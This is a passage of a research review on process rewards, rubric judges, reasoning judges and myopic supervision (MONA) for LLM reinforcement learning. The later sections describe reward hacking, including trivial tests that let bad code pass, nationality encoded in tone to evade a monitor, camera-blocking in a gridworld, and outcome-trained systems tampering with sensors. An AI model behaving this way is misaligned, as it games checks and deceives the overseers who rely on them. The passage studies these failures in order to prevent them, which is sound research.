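Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method called PROGRS that limits what step scores can do for wrong answers. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and each solution's training signal is

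A = A_outcome + λS.

A_outcome measures how the solution's answer compares with the group's average, S is a combined process score, and λ sets its weight. S is unchanged for solutions with right answers. For solutions with wrong answers, the method first subtracts from S the average process score of the group's wrong solutions. One wrong solution can still rank above another, but wrong solutions as a group gain nothing from fluent writing.

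In one example, the policy had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed without justification that all four were equal and got 3/4, but the right answer is about 0.81. Its tidy argument still received a process score of 0.736. Subtracting the average score of the wrong solutions, 0.643, reduced the bonus to 0.093.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, PROGRS reached 74.9 percent on MATH-500 and 59.0 percent on AMC23. Training on outcomes alone reached 69.7 and 52.0 percent, even with 16 solutions per problem instead of 8. These are averages over ten runs. PROGRS also had the help of a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, which produced the process scores and wasn't used in the outcome-only runs. On AIME 2024, a version without the subtraction did equally well, so it isn't clear how much the subtraction contributes to the gain.

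Step rewards can be computed without a learned scorer. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared the intermediate calculations of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with those in GSM8K's worked solutions and used the share that matched as the reward. They also subtracted points when a response had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

| Reward | Accuracy on GSM8K |
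|---|---|
| No training | 33.13 |
| Steps only | 63.73 |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.10 |
| 50% steps, 50% outcome | 57.40 |
| 10% steps, 90% outcome | 49.30 |
| Outcome only | 53.75 |

Step rewards clearly helped this model find right answers but, despite the claim in the paper's abstract, didn't clearly improve its reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22 percent of the traces from steps-only training were logically valid, compared with 40 percent for outcome-only training and 60 percent for the 90/10 mixture. The steps-only model also wrote the longest chains, with duplicated steps and contradictions. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the answer, so the comparison doesn't fully separate step rewards from outcome rewards.

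Recent results show gains from step rewards when the rewards are added to an answer check or based on exact reference steps. Learned step scores used alone still lead to reward hacking. All the positive results here come from maths problems and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they don't show whether the gains would hold in training on DeepSeek's scale.

### Agreement among several models

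Another objection is that a developer may not need a process reward model to choose among answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four independently trained models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) solve each problem once, then selected from 12 Qwen3-235B solutions the one whose answer most of the four shared. The table compares this cross-model consensus with other ways of choosing from the same 12 solutions. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

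| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of one model | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen process reward model, 7B | 92.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 29.3 |
| Qwen process reward model, 72B | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath outcome reward model, 72B | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Cross-model consensus | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Best possible choice | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |

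Consensus beat both process reward models on all four sets, though its lead over the larger one on GPQA could be due to chance, and each AIME set has only 30 problems. Consensus also had the advantage of fresh solutions from three other strong models, while each process reward model had to judge the candidates by itself. Generating four full solutions usually takes more compute than scoring existing ones, but this isn't extra work if the developer needs those solutions anyway.

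Liu attributes the result to different models making different mistakes. Repeated samples from one model tend to fail on the same problems, with an average error correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.47 for models from different companies. Among panels of equal size and average accuracy, the mixed ones did 12.5 to 16.7 points better on AIME 2024, but the advantage nearly disappeared on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

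Consensus can't detect a mistake that every model makes. If a model that fails gives the same popular wrong answer with probability s, then

P(all M models agree on that wrong answer) = s^M × P(all M models fail).

With four models, s = 0.5 and a 30 percent chance that all of them fail, this is about 2 percent. On GPQA, the panel's unanimous answer was marked wrong on 6 of 198 questions, though two of those were grading errors. In one real error, all four models gave an energy per mole when the answer key gave it per gram.

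These results concern selection more than reinforcement learning, although Liu also used agreement to pick training examples for two small models. This recovered most of the gain that real answers would have brought. For code, Liu compared what programs did with the same inputs rather than their text. But consensus compares only end results, so it can't identify a faulty step.

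## Judging by criteria: rubrics and the models that apply them

To score steps, someone has to decide what counts as one, which is hard for anything less orderly than a maths solution. With a rubric, a judge scores separate qualities of the output instead. For the Lyon trip, the judge can check whether the traveller has a room on both nights without knowing which step booked it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes using rubric scores in reinforcement learning either to supplement an answer check, which ignores the reasoning, or to provide a reward for tasks that have no answer check.

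### Writing the criteria

Experts can write rubrics, but training may need tens of thousands of them, so developers often have a language model write them. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave a model a question and a reference answer and asked for 7 to 20 criteria. They wanted the criteria to reflect expert knowledge, cover several kinds of quality and differ in importance. They also wanted each criterion to make sense on its own, so that a judge could check it separately. The model also labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely mistake to avoid).

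One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric lists the formula and the smaller dose as essential criteria, and an explanation of the partial correction as an important one. A response that stops at 780 passes the formula criterion but fails the dose criterion.

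A model that writes a checklist from the request alone may do little more than restate the request. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, tried to avoid this by having four small models answer each request first. A larger model then read these answers, which varied in quality, and listed the ways a response could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each. In a manual check on 50 requests, these checklists scored 90 out of 100 for testing one thing per criterion, compared with 68 for checklists written from the request alone. Policies trained on them did slightly better than policies trained on the request-only checklists on two of three tests of instruction following, and equally well on the third.

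Another approach builds a tree of criteria by repeatedly splitting broad qualities into narrower ones. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, compared such trees with criteria written by experts. According to one judge, the trees covered 57.4 percent of the experts' criteria, while a plain list covered 52.2 percent. Much of this advantage came from the extra calls to the model, since lists generated with the same number of calls averaged 56.8 percent. A second judge put the trees' coverage at 43.9 percent, so the measurement is rough.

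### From verdicts to a score

To combine separate verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues use the weighted sum from the first section but divide it by the total weight:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where each verdict c is 1 or 0. The division keeps the score between 0 and 1, so a request with seven criteria is comparable to one with twenty. Their weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

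Here is how two versions of the Lyon trip would score under these weights. The first has the hotel booking that starts a night late, and the second has correct bookings but nothing planned for Sunday.

| Criterion | Weight | Late hotel | Empty Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on the right days | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Room on both nights | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cost within 500 euros | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| An activity each day | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
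| Booking references in the final message | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The scores are equal, although most travellers would rather miss a boat trip than a bed. The same compensation affects averages of step scores.

Gunjal and colleagues phrase pitfalls positively, for example as "The response avoids misinformation", so that a good response earns the points. If mistakes had negative weights instead, scores could exceed 1. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the denominator (the sum of the weights) is 1, so a response that meets both good criteria and avoids the mistake scores 2.

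The alternative is to give the judge the whole list, with its labels, and ask for a single rating from 1 to 10. This needs no numerical weights, and the judge can consider how the criteria interact, but nobody can trace the rating back to individual verdicts.

Gunjal and colleagues tested both methods by training Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of science questions. Rating the whole list gave the best results overall. Compared with training on ratings from a judge without a rubric, it raised the model's score by up to 31 percent in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by up to 7 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question.

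A smaller experiment separates the effect of the rubric from the effect of the reference answer. It used 3,500 HealthBench requests for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
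| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8 |

Adding a rubric raised the score by 8 points when no reference answer was available. When one was available, turning it into a rubric added another 4 points. The model that wrote the rubrics seems to have done about as well as people, provided it had a reference answer to work from.

These gains probably overstate the improvement in medical quality. HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a policy that learned to satisfy that judge would also do well on the test. GPQA-Diamond has an answer key and avoids this problem, but the gain there was much smaller.

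#### Training on checklists

Viswanathan and colleagues used checklists to train a policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each of 130,000 requests, the policy wrote two responses. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model scored each response from 0 to 100 on every criterion, and they averaged 25 such scores to reduce noise. Where a program could check a criterion, such as whether the text contains a given word, they averaged the program's result with Qwen's score. They treated the response with the higher weighted mean as the better one, and trained on the 40 percent of pairs that differed most on at least one criterion.

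The table compares three sources of preferences on five tests. The FollowBench figures measure how often responses meet every constraint in the request, and the last two columns are win rates against a GPT-4 model.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
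| Same judge, no checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Same judge, with checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both used the same judge with nearly the same prompt. The checklist version was better on all five tests, although the checking programs account for some of the difference. For example, when asked to rate translations of a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of words from several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the jumble 0.

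The checklists did better on the three tests built around explicit constraints, where a list of requirements suits the task, but Skywork's reward model did better on both tests of general helpfulness. The title's claim that checklists are better than reward models is therefore too strong.

The checklists were also worse than the Skywork model at predicting which of two existing responses people prefer. On RewardBench, a standard test of this, they were right on 80.7 percent of difficult chat pairs and 88.5 percent of reasoning pairs, compared with 89.9 and 98.1 percent for Skywork. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote the RewardBench checklists without looking at sample answers, which may have weakened them. Even so, an evaluator's accuracy on fixed pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how much a policy will learn from it.

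### The case for judging parts separately

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued for separate judgements and mechanical addition in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A linear model predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of measurements. It is improper if its weights are chosen in some simple way, such as making them all equal, rather than optimised to fit past data. Dawes reviewed studies in which experts predicted outcomes such as students' later grades, and found that even equal-weight sums of the same information usually predicted better than the experts. He concluded that people are good at deciding which things matter and at measuring them one at a time, but bad at combining them.

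Equal weights do well because different weighted sums of the same measurements tend to rank cases similarly. Suppose a rubric has four criteria whose scores vary by the same amount, and their correct weights are 5, 1, 1 and 1. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of 0.76 with the correctly weighted one. If each pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 0.93. The choice of weights therefore matters less when responses that do well on one criterion tend to do well on the others, and more when a response fails only the most important criterion.

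Dawes's argument also depends on each measurement's effect having the same direction, whatever the values of the others. Higher test scores are a good sign for any student, but a hotel room from Friday to Sunday is useless if the trains are for another weekend. No weighted sum of separate scores for the room and the trains can express that. His main point still applies to judges that can verify single facts but lose track of them when forming an overall impression.

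Research on education reaches a similar but more cautious conclusion. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, summarise the distinction teachers make between analytic marking, which takes one criterion at a time and gives students feedback they can use, and holistic marking, which is faster but less informative. In a well-known review, *The Use of Scoring Rubrics* (2007), Jonsson and Svingby found that rubrics can make marking more consistent, especially if they are analytic, specific to the topic and accompanied by examples or training for the markers. They also found that a rubric doesn't by itself make the marks valid; two markers can agree perfectly while using criteria that leave out something important.

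#### Results on fixed outputs

The results for language-model judges are mixed. Gunjal and colleagues paired physician-approved answers with deliberately damaged versions and asked judges of several sizes to rate both. Giving the judges a rubric improved accuracy at every size, and most for the small ones. But the rubrics were based on reference answers, so damaging a correct answer was likely to violate at least one criterion.

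Qian and colleagues used response pairs from existing preference tests to compare a judge without a rubric, two rubrics written in one attempt, and their own method, ARTS-Hybrid, which builds a tree and tries out the criteria on sample responses. The table shows how often each picked the preferred response.

| Test | No rubric | Rubric from the request | Rubric from request and responses | ARTS-Hybrid |
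|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 63.14 | 58.57 | 61.43 | 64.29 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 61.24 | 60.47 | 59.69 | 64.34 |
| RewardBench, chat | 87.15 | 82.40 | 86.87 | 89.39 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 58.11 | 64.47 | 59.87 | 68.20 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 52.92 | 56.25 | 55.00 | 55.63 |
| RewardBench 2, focus | 79.80 | 80.27 | 84.44 | 85.59 |

Both simple rubrics lowered accuracy on the first three tests and raised it on the other three, so a rubric written in one attempt does not reliably improve on an ordinary judge. Only the more elaborate method raised accuracy on all six, and it uses much more computing per request.

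One reason for the mixed results is that judges often get individual verdicts wrong. Qian and colleagues took responses that met every criterion in an expert rubric and edited each to break exactly one. Two large models then checked the criteria one by one. One model identified the broken criterion and passed all the others in only 26.8 percent of cases, and the other did so in 33.9 percent. Their single verdicts may still be fairly accurate, because a judge that is right 88 percent of the time, with independent errors, will get ten verdicts in a row right only 28 percent of the time. But a judge applying a long rubric will usually get at least one verdict wrong.

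Telling the judge which broader quality each criterion belonged to raised these figures to 30.8 and 37.3 percent. When an edit broke criteria in several branches of the tree, letting one judge skip whole branches that looked fine lowered its success rate from 23.9 to 16.4 percent, because one wrong decision to skip a branch hid every fault inside it.

### Weights and ways of combining verdicts

The method of combining verdicts seems to make little difference on average. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and compared three methods. The baseline was a plain sum weighted by each criterion's importance, from 1 to 5. The other two were a sum that works up the tree branch by branch, and WU, a weighting scheme from earlier research that is meant to stop overlapping criteria from counting twice.

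| Combination | Accuracy, DeepSeek judge | Accuracy, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain weighted sum | 73.20 | 73.00 |
| Tree | 72.60 | 71.33 |
| Plain sum with WU | 72.20 | 73.27 |
| Tree with WU | 72.53 | 71.33 |

The only improvement over the plain sum is 0.27 points, which is well within chance. This doesn't quite show that weights are unimportant, since all four methods use weights of some kind. Gunjal and colleagues tested this more directly by training policies with and without importance labels. The policy trained without them scored higher on HealthBench (38.8 against 37.2). Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9, so the choice of criteria mattered more than their weights, as Dawes would have predicted.

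But averages over thousands of chat responses can hide the cases that matter for a plan. If few test pairs contain a response that fails only on something essential, a rule that handles such failures badly will lose very little accuracy.

#### Unequal gains

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* analyses judges that return a degree of confidence for each criterion, calculated as

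D = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where the p's are the judge's probabilities for the two answers. The gain of criterion k, written Δ_k, is the average D for responses that meet the criterion minus the average for those that don't. A judge may be very confident about whether a text has three paragraphs and much less so about whether it is persuasive. The first criterion then has a larger gain and moves the total further. If criterion k has weight w_k, its effective weight is w_k Δ_k.

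For K criteria with equal weights, the difference in total score between responses i and j splits exactly into three parts:

R_i − R_j = Δ̄(S_i − S_j)/K + G + E.

S is the number of criteria a response actually meets and Δ̄ is the average gain, so the first part favours the response that meets more criteria. G compares the gains of the criteria that only i meets with those that only j meets. E is the remaining noise in the judge's scores.

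Suppose the gains for four Lyon criteria are 35 for the trains, 10 for the room, 15 for the activities and 20 for the cost, with an average of 20. Trip A meets every criterion except the trains, and trip B meets only the trains and the cost. A meets one more criterion than B, so the first part is 20/4 = 5. The cost cancels out because both trips meet it, so G is [(10 − 20) + (15 − 20) − (35 − 20)]/4 = −7.5. Without noise, the difference is 5 − 7.5 = −2.5, and trip B wins only because the judge is more confident about trains.

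Such reversals also occur in real data. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the scores ordered 99.0 percent of pairs correctly when G was positive but only 86.4 percent when it was negative. Rescaling every criterion to make the gains equal, the obvious remedy, made the rankings worse, even with the true labels available for the rescaling. The share of groups in perfect order fell from 75.3 to 70.3 percent on one dataset and from 14.9 to 12.4 percent on another, partly because dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion. Reducing the scores to verdicts of 1 or 0 was worse still on the first dataset, at 31.4 percent, because it creates many ties.

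The paper therefore proposes limiting how far any one criterion can move the total, and reports better rankings with this method than with the alternatives it tested. It defines the correct order by the number of criteria each response meets, so the results measure how closely scores follow a rubric in which everything counts equally, not whether people would prefer the same response. For the Lyon trips, a traveller might well prefer the one with the right trains, which the judge scored higher only by accident.

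### Measuring the quality of a rubric

Most studies assess a rubric by what happens when a judge uses it, which makes it hard to tell a bad rubric from a bad judge. Aich and colleagues instead examine the rubric itself, with methods from educational testing. One is the content validity ratio, which Lawshe proposed in 1975. A panel of N people votes on whether a criterion is essential, and

CVR = (votes for essential − N/2) / (N/2).

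The result is 1 if everyone votes for the criterion, 0.6 if four out of five do, and −1 if no one does. Aich and colleagues use a panel of five experts simulated by GPT-5.5, each with a different professional profile.

Another measure, failure score retention, captures compensation. It is the highest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one criterion that most of the panel considers essential and meeting all the others. If the panel considers the first three criteria in the Lyon rubric above essential, the value is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. If it considers the activities criterion essential too, the value rises to 1 − 0.7/4 = 0.825. The average was 0.95 for 60 rubrics written by human experts, so a response could typically fail an essential criterion and lose only 5% of its score. These rubrics come from GDPval and Terminal-Bench, two collections of long professional and technical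 tasks for agents. Long tasks need many criteria, and each extra criterion with a positive weight reduces the share of the score that depends on each of the others.

In 48 of the 60 rubrics, the weights could be compared with the panel's votes. The correlation was weak, averaging 0.195, and in 10 rubrics it was negative, meaning that criteria rated essential by fewer panel members tended to get more weight. Aich and colleagues describe these 10 rubrics as weighted backwards. But the panel is one language model in five roles, and five votes are a coarse measure, so some of the disagreements may be due to panel errors or chance.

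#### Diagnosing faults

Aich and colleagues list nine ways in which a rubric can fail:

- Subjective wording.
- Criteria that a judge has no evidence to check.
- Criteria that combine several requirements.
- Missing criteria.
- Criteria that don't fit the task.
- Criteria so rigid that they reject good alternatives.
- Duplicates.
- Criteria that a response can satisfy without doing the work.
- Badly distributed weights.

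To test whether their measurements could tell these faults apart, they damaged the 60 rubrics in known ways, producing 720 faulty versions. A simple classifier used the changes in 17 measurements to identify which of eight faults a rubric had, and it was right 75.0 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, which read the rubrics and named the fault directly, was right 56.7 percent of the time and recognised only 18 percent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. They tested bad weights separately.

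The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it received the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one version. Someone with a new rubric has no original to compare it with, so the classifier's accuracy in ordinary use is unknown.

Merging several criteria into one makes a rubric harder to apply, but it raised the measured average relevance of the criteria, because a compound criterion relates to more of the task. Selecting rubrics by average relevance will therefore tend to favor worse ones.

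A criterion can also read well but fail to distinguish good responses from bad. Qian and colleagues tried revised criteria on six sample responses per request and kept those that separated the responses well and on which two judges agreed. This test alone selected criteria that didn't fit the task 17.8 percent of the time. Removing unsuitable criteria before the test solved that problem and gave the best accuracy on new responses, but this was only 49.9 percent, compared with 48.1 percent for unrevised criteria. The practical benefit is doubtful, given the accuracy so close to one half and the sample of 750 pairs.

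### Judges that reason before they score

A judge model can also choose its own criteria. Developers can train it to do this with pairs of responses where they already know which is better.

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes EvalPlanner, a method in which the judge writes an evaluation plan, carries it out on two responses and then names the better one. In one example, a user asks for only the name and type of a pub from a description. The plan is to check that both attributes are there, that their values match the text and that nothing else has been added. One response also lists the location and price range, so the judge picks the other one.

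Training works as follows:

1. Create pairs with a known winner. For ordinary requests, a model answers both the real request and a slightly altered one, and the answer to the altered request counts as worse. For maths problems, solutions with right answers beat those with wrong answers.
2. Have the judge write five plans per request without seeing the responses, so that a plan can't simply argue for one of them.
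3. Have the judge carry out each plan eight times, four with the responses in each order.
4. Sort the results by whether the verdict was right. Train the judge to imitate some of the successful ones, then to prefer successful ones to failures.
5. Repeat the preference training on new requests, with the improved judge writing the plans.

The preference training is again DPO, whose loss for a preferred text a and a rejected text b is

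L = −log σ(β[log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a text, π₀ is the probability under a frozen earlier copy, and β is a constant. This is the preference loss with a log-probability ratio in place of the reward model's score.

According to Saha and colleagues, the method improves both the plans and their execution. But in their formula for the training pairs, the preferred and rejected texts share the same plan, so the plan cancels out of the loss. If the training followed the formula, DPO directly taught the judge only how to carry out plans. The plans would then have improved through the earlier imitation stage or as a side effect of DPO.

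An experiment with a version trained on 2,500 maths problems shows where the gains come from. Before this training, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.0 on RewardBench. Training it to give verdicts without reasoning raised the score to 86.2, and training it to imitate successful reasoning raised it to 86.8. Preference training, which contrasts successful and failed reasoning, brought it to 90.5. Most of the gain therefore came from that contrast, and very little came from writing out the reasoning.

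In a related test, judges whose plans could take any form scored 86.8, compared with 83.9 for judges that had to write a list of criteria and 84.8 for judges that had to write verification questions. Free-form plans can include a reference answer or an order of checks, which a list of criteria leaves out.

#### Reinforcement learning on known preferences

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges with reinforcement learning. The judge first classifies the request as chat or reasoning. For chat, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then compares the two responses against it. For reasoning tasks, including maths and code, it solves the problem itself, then compares the responses with its solution.

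Training has two stages. The judge first learns to imitate about 8,700 explanations, written by stronger models, of why the better response is better. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it judges new pairs and receives a reward of +1 for picking the preferred response and −1 for picking the other, so guessing earns nothing on average. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also applies. Chen and colleagues report that reinforcement learning without the first stage doesn't bring out the model's full ability.

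The table gives accuracy on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether an evaluator notices small differences in content and ignores style. The first two models only return a score, and the other three write out their reasoning.

| Evaluator | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 70.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma, 27B | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 85.4 | 69.5 |
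| EvalPlanner, from Llama-3.3-70B | 93.8 | 82.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 90.9 | 83.9 |

On RewardBench, reasoning gives no advantage over a good reward model that only returns a score. On RM-Bench, the two trained reasoning judges, EvalPlanner and RM-R1, lead by more than 11 points. Their scores come from separate papers, whose RM-Bench results for the same model differ by about 2 points, so the small gap between the two judges means little.

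The gains seem to be larger where one response is objectively right. On the PPE benchmark, EvalPlanner raised the Llama model's accuracy from 65.7 to 70.2 percent for pairs with a checkable answer. For pairs ranked by real users, accuracy fell slightly, from 65.9 to 65.6 percent.

*mR3* (Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) extends reasoning judges to 72 languages. It learns by imitating written reasoning and accepts any rubric the user supplies. On multilingual tests, it outperformed GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model up to nine times its size.

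EvalPlanner's training and RM-R1's reinforcement learning stage both assess the judge's reasoning only by its final verdict. With only two responses to choose from, a judge with a poor rubric will often pick the right one, and training then rewards the rubric along with the choice. Training on final answers has the same weakness. This weakness matters more to a developer who wants to use the judge's explanation to find a fault than to one who only needs the verdict.

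### Evidence on long outputs

Almost none of this research tested judges on plans or agents' traces. Gunjal and colleagues leave tool use and other agent tasks to future work. Viswanathan and colleagues trained on conversations of at most two turns, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Aich and colleagues used rubrics for long agent tasks, but they evaluated only the rubrics themselves and had no judge apply them to outputs.

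The reasoning judges are tested on pairs of chat responses, maths solutions and programs. Some of the maths solutions have many steps, but RM-R1 judges them by solving the problem itself and comparing its solution with the ones given. That works well when there is one right answer. There are many good ways to plan a weekend in Lyon, however, so a plan could differ from RM-R1's and still be good.

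The closest evidence comes from a test that Saha and colleagues built from requests with one to five constraints. In each of its 205 pairs, one response meets all the constraints and the other doesn't. A verdict counts only if the judge gives it again when the two responses are shown in the opposite order.

| Constraints | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, untrained | 55.3 | 61.9 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 45.5 |
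| EvalPlanner, from Llama-3.3-70B | 72.3 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 61.5 | 57.6 |

Training helped at every level, but accuracy still fell by about 15 points between one constraint and five. There are only about 40 pairs per level, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. The responses are also short, whereas a judge of an agent's work may have to check a dozen requirements against hundreds of actions.

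## Scoring plans before they are carried out

An evaluator has to predict how well a plan will work, because none of it has happened yet. For the Lyon plan, it can add up the prices and check that the trains and the hotel cover the same weekend. It can't determine whether the hotel will still have a room when the agent tries to book, or whether bad weather will cancel the boat trip. A symbolic planner can't help either, because it needs a formal model of the problem, and nobody has one for a weekend away or a research project.

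The alternative to scoring a plan in advance is to carry it out and score the result. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) calls this the ideal evaluation for a research plan but considers it infeasible for most research. Medicine, for example, has no accurate simulator, and real-world trial and error could waste resources and raise ethical problems.

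### The argument for supervising process

*The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, argues that it is often better to train AI systems on judgments made in advance than on results. It distinguishes outcome-based systems, which developers optimise as a whole for their final results, from process-based ones, which are built from parts that people understand and whose reasoning people supervise directly. An outcome-based business adviser would learn from which hires and product launches made money, while a process-based adviser would learn to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who could use AI tools to examine them.

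One reason to prefer the second adviser is that the outcomes of many important decisions, such as the effects of a policy over thirty years, arrive too late to train on. The other reason is that a system trained on measured outcomes has an incentive to raise the measurement by any means, which for a very capable system could include tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions.

The argument depends on dividing a long task into short parts that make sense separately. A literature review divides fairly well, since one can ask whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its participants resemble the people in question. Ought considers this division the fundamental problem and doesn't claim to have solved it for most tasks. It also concedes that outcome-based training is very attractive, because optimising the whole system nearly always gives better results on any single metric.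 DeepSeek's later decision to train R1 on checked answers is consistent with this.

### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

The forum post *Thoughts on process based supervision* traces the idea back through Ought to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and gives "MONA" as a newer name for it. The name comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, who turned the idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. It stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected return, so an action gets credit for every later reward that it makes possible. MONA maximises only

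r_t + A_t,

where r_t is the immediate reward and A_t is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects of success. The overseer can be a person or a model, and makes the estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The policy can still learn to make long plans, but only because the overseer recognises their early steps as useful.

The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets an undeserved reward through two or more steps, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. The simplest test is a grid with two boxes, where the agent should push one box into a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 points for every move. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can cheat by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the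 hole.

Suppose the honest route takes 10 moves and the cheating route takes 25. The total rewards are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours cheating. Now suppose the approval for each move is the change in the expected total reward of an agent that follows the honest route. A move towards the hole shortens that route by one move and earns 0.01 of approval, which cancels the 0.01 penalty for moving. A move towards blocking the camera lengthens the route by one move, so it loses 0.01 in approval on top of the 0.01 penalty. The MONA agent has no reason to make that move, even if it could work out what would follow.

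Farquhar and colleagues found that fully myopic training didn't produce cheating in this grid, while training over longer horizons did. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without cheating.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was also trained on two tasks with two steps each. Both training methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the second step also influenced the first step.

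In the programming task, the policy wrote tests for a problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learned to write trivial tests that bad code could pass. Its training reward was high, but its code did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, the training reward was lower but the code was better.

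In the loan task, the model rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning avoided the penalties but still conveyed nationality through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA policy's decisions were about as accurate as the permitted information allowed, and changing the applicant's nationality didn't affect them.

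#### Where approval can come from

The protection disappears if the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model finish the loan task and used the outcome as approval for the first step. The policy again hid nationality in its tone, because this affected the frozen model's decisions. This rules out rollout labels as a source of approval, since they also measure what happens after a step. A developer would need people or judges to assess the step itself.

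In the safest version, the overseer asks whether an action would help them complete the task themselves, but this excludes plans they couldn't carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better to estimate how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, because evaluating a plan is easier than making and executing one. The overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. In the loan task, though, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing why the forecast was high.

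#### The cost of relying on foresight

A policy trained this way can't learn a good plan if the evaluator fails to see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, and an overseer would probably have given it low approval, but it later proved brilliant. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as code that stores the expected test answers. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and correct those systems' reward hacking.

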